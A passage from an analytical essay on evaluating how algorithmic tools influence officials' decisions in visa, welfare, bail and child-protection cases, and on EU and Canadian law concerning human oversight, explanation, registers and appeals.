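Random assignment deals with several of these problems. If chance alone determines in which cases officials see the tool's output, the cases with and without it should be alike on average, and a difference between the decisions in the two groups is an estimate of the tool's influence. The procedure can be simple. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the risk formula's printout if the last digit was even. Prosecutors could not influence which group a case joined because only the clerk knew the pending numbers.

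A trial that shows officials a tool in only some cases relies on the assumption that seeing it in one case does not affect their decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that it often does, because people try to be consistent. Suppose an official starts following a tool only once she has seen it in more than 60 per cent of her cases. A trial that shows it in half of them will find no influence, but she will follow it every time once the agency introduces it everywhere. Officials may also respond less if the tool flags more people than they can deal with, or if they see it make mistakes.

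Raji and Liu point to a remedy from economics, which is to choose at random which cases get the tool and also vary the share of those cases from one official to the next. This requires many officials, and the Dane County trial had one judge. The unit of randomization matters too. Colorado's trial kept each household in the same group, whereas an earlier trial in another agency randomized by team and day, so a family reported again could switch groups.

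Any such trial withholds a possible benefit from some people or exposes others to a possible harm. This is easiest to justify when the agency does not know whether the tool helps or harms people. The law may also rule out a comparison with an algorithm that decides alone, as it did in Colorado.

In a staggered introduction, the agency introduces the tool in some offices before others, and researchers compare how decisions change in each. No office has to go without the tool permanently. Few agencies can switch every office over on the same day anyway, so this requires little change to their plans. But the comparison works only if decisions in all the offices would have changed in parallel without the tool.

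It is doubtful that comparing offices that started early with those that started later would show the effect of Canada's visitor-visa triage tool. The tool was introduced first in China and India, and IRCC (2022) announced its extension to all other countries in January 2022. The pandemic began between those two steps and affected travel from different countries differently. Introducing the tool to offices in random order would have made the comparison much stronger, but a department with a backlog naturally starts where the queue is longest.

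A software fault can create a comparison that no ethics committee would let researchers set up. After one such fault in Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. They also describe a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

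The design assumes that the fault is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. This was not entirely true in Allegheny County, where the fault mattered most for families whose history could be lost from the calculation. The design also measures something slightly different from D_i(1) and D_i(0), because workers had a score in both situations. It shows how they responded to a different score, but not what they would have done without one. Nobody can schedule a fault, and an agency that finds one has to repair it immediately. Researchers then depend on the agency to keep the wrong outputs and admit to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that such faults are common but that organisations are rarely open about them.

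Asking an official to decide before and after seeing the tool's output comes closest to the definition, because it yields two decisions by the same person on the same case. Her first answer is a fair stand-in for D_i(0) only if she works as hard on it as she would if she had no tool. She may also be reluctant to change an answer she has already given, which would make the tool look less influential than it normally is. The ethical problems are small for applicants, because nobody has to go without the tool, but larger for officials if supervisors can use the first answers to judge them. The main drawback is the time required. With a summary tool, an official would have to read the whole file before opening the summary, and the agency could do that only for a sample of cases.

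In duplicate blind review, a second official decides the same file without the tool and without knowing the first official's answer. This avoids the problem of commitment, but the two officials may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose an official with the tool and an official without it disagree on 15 of 100 files, while two officials without the tool disagree on 12. The tool may then account for little of the disagreement. The agency therefore needs both comparisons, which means paying for two extra reviews of some files. It must also decide in advance what to do when the second official would have approved someone whom the first refused, because it would be hard to defend keeping that answer only as research data and letting the refusal stand.

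### Measuring one visa-triage system

Canada's visitor-visa triage system approves eligibility for Tier 1 applicants, while officers assess everyone else, so Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) would need to measure the system's influence on each group separately.

IRCC has nearly measured its model's influence on Tier 1 applications. Nalbandian (2021) explains in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* that officers review a tenth of these files every day without knowing that the model has approved them. Up to February 2020, the model met IRCC's standard of 99 per cent agreement with the officers. If it only just met that standard for the first 55,000 automatic approvals, officers would have found about 550 of those applicants ineligible. The model's influence on eligibility is therefore small and favours applicants.

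It is less clear whose decision the software replaced. Nalbandian reports that a director general who approved the officer-written rules became the decision-maker of record for every automatic approval. Strictly, D_i(0), the decision without the software, is what the director general would have decided after reading 55,000 files. The blind reviewers' answers are a more sensible comparison, although they come from people other than the director general.

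The refusals that worry applicants are in Tiers 2 and 3, which this check leaves out. Officers can infer that a file they have to assess in full was not routine. IRCC could test whether this inference affects their decisions by sending a random sample of applications from all three tiers, in their usual proportions, to a mixed queue. Officers working on that queue could not assume that the easy cases had been removed. The software would still assign every file a tier, but officers would not see the tier and it would not affect who got the file.

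Researchers would then compare Tier 2 files in the mixed queue with Tier 2 files in the ordinary one, and do the same for Tier 3. Suppose officers refuse 30 per cent of Tier 2 applicants in the ordinary queue and 25 per cent in the mixed one (invented figures). The sorting would account for a net 5 refusals per 100 Tier 2 applicants. By the usual statistical formula, a study with about 1,250 Tier 2 files in each queue would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

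An officer who switched between the queues every hour would carry her habits from one to the other, so IRCC should randomly assign officers to a queue for several weeks at a time. In practice the comparison would also need more files, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other and each file therefore adds less information. The applicants most affected would be Tier 1 visitors in the mixed queue, who would wait longer for a full review, as a tenth of Tier 1 visitors already do.

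The work-permit tools would be easier to study, because IRCC could leave the triage column in the spreadsheet blank for a random half of the files. A before-and-after test on a small sample would suit a summary tool.

To make these comparisons possible, an agency would have to keep the following for every application:

- the information as the applicant submitted it, and each later change, with the time and the name of whoever made it
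- the software's output, including the tier, any flags, the rule that produced them and the version of the rules, even if no officer saw it
- the reason the file went to a particular queue and officer, and the odds if the agency used a lottery
- a copy of what the officer had on the screen, including any summary
- the documents the officer opened, and the times of opening and deciding
- any provisional answer, the final decision and the reasons the officer wrote at the time
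- later events, such as a second review, a court ruling, a new application or a visitor's failure to leave

IRCC says it already keeps part of this for the work-permit tools, with an audit trail that records the system's recommendations and the version used, and a separate process that logs overrides. The questionnaire's questions about the audit trail do not cover what the officer saw. A log of what officers saw would also be a minute-by-minute record of them at work. If managers could use it to find slow readers, officers would soon learn to click through documents quickly, and the data would be less useful. The agency would do better to give access to researchers but not to managers.

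The record of later events will always be incomplete, because nobody finds out whether a visitor whom Canada refused would have gone home on time. This makes it harder to tell whether a tool's influence improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly overcame this problem in Dane County by using random assignment, which made the groups of cases with and without the tool's recommendation alike. About the same share of people in each group would therefore have committed a new crime if the judge had released them without bail. This let the researchers use the crimes they observed to tell whether the judge made more mistakes in one group than in the other, though not how many mistakes the judge made in either. They found that the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

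### What the comparison leaves out

All these designs compare decisions on an existing application, so they miss any effect the tool has on what people submit. The Reddit users whom Das and colleagues studied asked each other whether an American visa would speed things up and whether to apply with their children or alone. If people change their applications to suit a system they can only guess at, both D_i(1) and D_i(0) already reflect those changes.

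The timing of a decision can matter as much as its outcome. One woman in the study was due to give birth in November and wanted her parents with her, but IRCC had already refused them once. If triage delayed a new application until December and an officer then approved it, each of these designs would record an approval and no influence from the tool.

Experiments also don't measure whether the person could understand the decision and respond to it. Another user described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had reported C$1,500 in funds. The refusal said that his assets and financial situation were insufficient for his trip, and the user asked, "Is this not enough?" Even if a perfect experiment showed that no tool had influenced the officer, the friend would still not know how much money to show. If a tool had decided the application but the letter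 had stated the amount required, he could have replied with a bank statement.

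## Can human review, explanation and appeal restore agency?

Lawmakers worried about government software have mostly responded by requiring a person to review its output before it takes effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that take this approach, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of these seven defines the term precisely, but they generally say reviewers should understand the software, consider other information and be free to overrule it.

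### Green's case against human oversight

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, as American judges did when they overrode recommendations to release defendants. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. An explanation that helps an applicant contest a score could therefore make the reviewing official less critical of it.

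Green also thinks human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

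Oversight can also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a public report before using it in high-stakes decisions. The report would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion, such as calculating a grant from an income table, software could make it largely by itself if tests showed that it was reliable. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, officials would decide alone. In mixed cases they would also decide alone, unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The public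 or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Such a rule would probably have forced the Polish labour ministry to defend its 20–60–20 split in public. But public review does not guarantee a good tool. The Arkansas court lifted its ban on the home-care formula once the state held public hearings.

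Newer evidence is more favourable to human review than Green's survey. In the Colorado trial, child-protection workers who saw a risk score apparently did better than the score would have done alone. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, but weighs this against a larger body of discouraging results. Workers in both places had information besides the score. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines how the design of the system, the reviewer and the working environment affect whether oversight works. This approach is compatible with Green's proposal, which would require agencies to test such conditions.

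The tests may be harder to carry out than the proposal implies. An agency can count how often caseworkers misapply a benefit rule, but there is no agreed measure of whether an officer refused a visitor fairly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accepts that oversight can become symbolic, and adds that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into checkable criteria. Green's default also favours existing practice, which may be bad. For example, nobody would have asked the old Dutch grants office to publish a justification for giving a girl a smaller grant because she could sew.

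### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the best-known law against solely automated decisions, gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies would usually rely on the last exception.

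Read literally, Article 22 does not cover a score that an official or a bank clerk then approves. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

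If the court had accepted this argument, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The lender could not have given her one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

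The case concerned private companies, but the reasoning could apply to public agencies. Polish clerks rarely changed a profile, so a court might well have found that they drew strongly on the points score. The score was calculated by simple addition, but that would not have mattered because Article 22 covers automated processing in general, not just machine learning.

Under the ruling, a state can still authorise such scores by law, but the law must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. In practice, this again relies on human review, with the weaknesses Green describes, although people can also challenge the result.

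It is also uncertain how much a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, according to which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A risk flag that leads to refusal in 40 per cent of cases might fall outside the ruling even if it changed many of those decisions. Conversely, a lender might agree with nearly every score because it would have made the same decisions without them.

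The test could also encourage agencies to have officials override the system more often, so that their decisions do not count as automated. Green criticises earlier official guidance for treating frequent agreement with the system as a warning sign, because extra overrides do not help anyone if officials make them in the wrong cases.

The European Commission has proposed a new version of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the EU's national governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

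### What counts as an explanation

A person who has the right to contest an automated decision still needs to know what to say against it. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

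The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation would help the woman in the earlier invented example, whose home care fell from twenty hours a week to ten. Suppose she scored 21 points and needed 23 to keep her twenty hours. The agency could tell her that two more points for help with washing would have been enough. She could then ask her aide for a statement about washing, instead of gathering evidence on all eight questions.

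An explanation of this kind might reveal a programming error. If Arkansas had told people with cerebral palsy that their diagnosis made no difference to their hours, somebody might have noticed that the vendor had coded it wrongly. But the agency would have had to choose to mention the diagnosis, and an agency that chooses which changes to describe can leave out those that would reveal an error.

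The court also limited trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information. A company that invokes it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access in every case involving trade secrets. This protection is weaker than what Idaho's participants won, because a judge may see the formula while the applicant does not. But vendors may accept it more readily, and Idaho lost its new assessment when the vendor refused to let participants see the manual.

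### The AI Act's postponed duties

The right that the court recognised in C-203/22 depends on the decision being automated. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that officials make using the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many systems for public benefits and visas. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 14** requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes the overseers' task as detecting errors, discriminatory results and other outputs that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.
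- **Article 26** requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. It must also tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.
- **Article 86** lets an affected person ask what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were.

Article 86 of the AI Act could help someone who has no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR because an official really did consider their case. But the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It probably would not have covered the Polish points score, or the Arkansas formula if Arkansas were in the EU.

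None of this has been properly tested yet. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed on fixed dates for the duty to inform people, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The resulting amendment took effect in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits and visas, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will presumably help few people before then.

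### Departments that assess themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to assess its own system with a questionnaire before using it. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the department publishes the results. Under the 2021 text quoted by Green, a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

Critics object that departments do not rate their own systems as high impact. Departments have a reason not to, since they answer the assessment questions themselves and a higher rating means more work for them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, rated its visitor-visa triage at the second level, moderate impact. The department can defend this rating because a refused visitor can apply again, but a second application may take too long for a woman who wants her parents with her when she gives birth.

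Departments also judge whether the directive covers a tool. IRCC maintains that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. On that view the directive does not apply to Chinook, so even candid answers to the questionnaire would make no difference.

The government defends the scheme by arguing that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. A tool that sorts routine forms should not need the same checks as one that could lead to someone losing their home, and the department knows its own system best. Publication also lets outsiders examine the assessments, as Das and colleagues did with IRCC's assessment of the triage system. These are good reasons to use a questionnaire, but they don't justify letting departments score themselves. An outside body could rescore a sample of the assessments to check whether departments' ratings are too low.

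### What a public register leaves out

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed Dutch municipality's register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people coded from legislation and does not use machine learning.

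The entry lists Avola's data sources and the laws it implements, explains how to complain, and stresses that caseworkers make the final decision. It also reports that the municipality has assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but gives only the answer "Yes" for each assessment. Readers cannot find out who took part, what they concluded or which version of Avola they examined.

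The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, in which they found no evidence of violations and no error rate. When asked about errors, the municipality had said that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. A person reading the register would reasonably assume that somebody had checked how often errors occur.

The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they have time to disagree with Avola. Another, from the ombudsman's office, said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The participants also doubted that citizens would use freedom-of-information requests to get the missing documents.

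A study of eight people and one tool cannot show what registers generally omit, and the researchers' scenarios of wrongful refusals are hypothetical. Registers can still be useful. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that registers make organisations review their own systems. They recommend designing registers for journalists, ombudsmen and advocacy groups as well as the general public. That seems sensible, since someone who has just lost a benefit needs to know what happened in their own case, while an ombudsman can look for the same mistake in many cases.

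### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

Agencies usually defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would let people cheat or cost a vendor its trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose questioning both arguments. In a principal-agent problem, someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. Here the public is the principal, and the agencies and vendors are its agents. An agency might hide a formula to prevent fraud or to conceal an embarrassing mistake in it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

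Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of cheating only under four conditions:

1. The formula uses imperfect stand-ins for what the agency really wants to know.
2. People can change the facts or answers it uses.
3. Doing so is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

At Polish job centres, answers about motivation could meet all four conditions, but age could not, so the ministry could have published the points given for age without this risk.

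Trade secrecy is an even weaker argument against disclosure when a government builds its own tool, as Idaho did with its budget formula, because the public has already paid for the work. If a vendor builds a tool to order, the contract can cover the development cost. The argument is stronger for products that vendors sell to many customers.

Cofone and Strandburg would use patterns of error to decide when an agency must disclose more. Suppose a home-care formula wrongly cuts hours for 120 people in 1,000 and wrongly raises them for 20 (invented figures), so that most of its mistakes save the agency money. Under the proposal, this imbalance, or a large difference in errors between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of disclosure. Unless the agency rebutted it with a good explanation, it would have to reveal more, perhaps first to an auditor and then to the public.

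This scheme is still a proposal, and it would work only if somebody knew which decisions were wrong. Idaho had never checked how many people got too little, and the Dutch municipality had no error rate for Avola. An agency could avoid the presumption by not counting its mistakes. To prevent this, independent assessors could re-examine a random sample of cases.

### Making it easier to disagree

In Poland, agreeing with the tool was quicker than departing from it. An agency could remove that difference by requiring officials to give reasons for either choice. Officials might respond with stock sentences, as many did with Chinook, so it would be better to ask for a particular fact from the file that supports the result. This too is only a proposal. Green notes that some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but lists these practices among those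 that researchers still need to evaluate.

Better evidence supports making officials record a provisional answer before they see the tool's suggestion. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with algorithms. But it takes time, which the Polish clerks, for example, did not have.

Workload studies suggest that time matters, but none of the trials described so far varied how long officials had for each case. An agency that wanted to guarantee enough time would do better to limit each official's caseload than to require a minimum number of minutes per file, because an official can leave a file open without reading it.

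Officials also need protection if they override a tool and turn out to be wrong. They can blame the software if they follow a bad score, but they are personally answerable for an override. Managers could review random samples of overrides and of decisions that followed the tool, judge both by the same standard, and promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override. No trial has isolated the effect of such a promise either.

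### Appeals that can change the result

Green objects to relying on appeals because the person has already suffered the harm and must then do the work of correcting it. Many people do not know how. An appeal also helps only if the reviewer can change the decision. Idaho's reconsideration procedure let reviewers adjust budgets, and they raised most of those they examined. In Arkansas, few appeals had succeeded by one point in the litigation, though others may still have been pending. People choose whether to appeal, so neither state's record is a fair test of its procedure, but we would expect this difference if Idaho's reviewers had more power to change decisions.

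Access to the formula has been tried in practice but not tested in an experiment. Courts ordered disclosure in Idaho and Poland, which let people check how officials had reached a figure or a profile. Nobody has measured how many more people won appeals in Idaho as a result, and Poland allowed no appeal against a profile.

Who pays for a mistake during an appeal also matters. Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that welfare systems become more controlling when recipients bear the consequences of errors. Agencies can easily count savings and detected fraud, but not the harm they prevented. If the state continues benefits during an appeal, as Arkansas agreed to do in its 2023 settlement, it bears more of the cost and has a reason to decide quickly.

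Dedyaev regards appeals as the only built-in way to reverse this drift. Reversing it by other means can be very slow. Michigan introduced its MiDAS system through a single administrative decision, and the system falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

Individual appeals will not prevent another MiDAS if the agency treats each error as isolated. In the Dutch municipality, complaints about Avola go back to the caseworker responsible, and de Troya and colleagues found no sign that anyone analysed them together. After every successful appeal, an agency could check whether the same rule had affected anyone else. With such a check in place, Arkansas would have looked for other people in the wrong group once Ethel Jacobs's case revealed the software error, without each of them having to find a lawyer.
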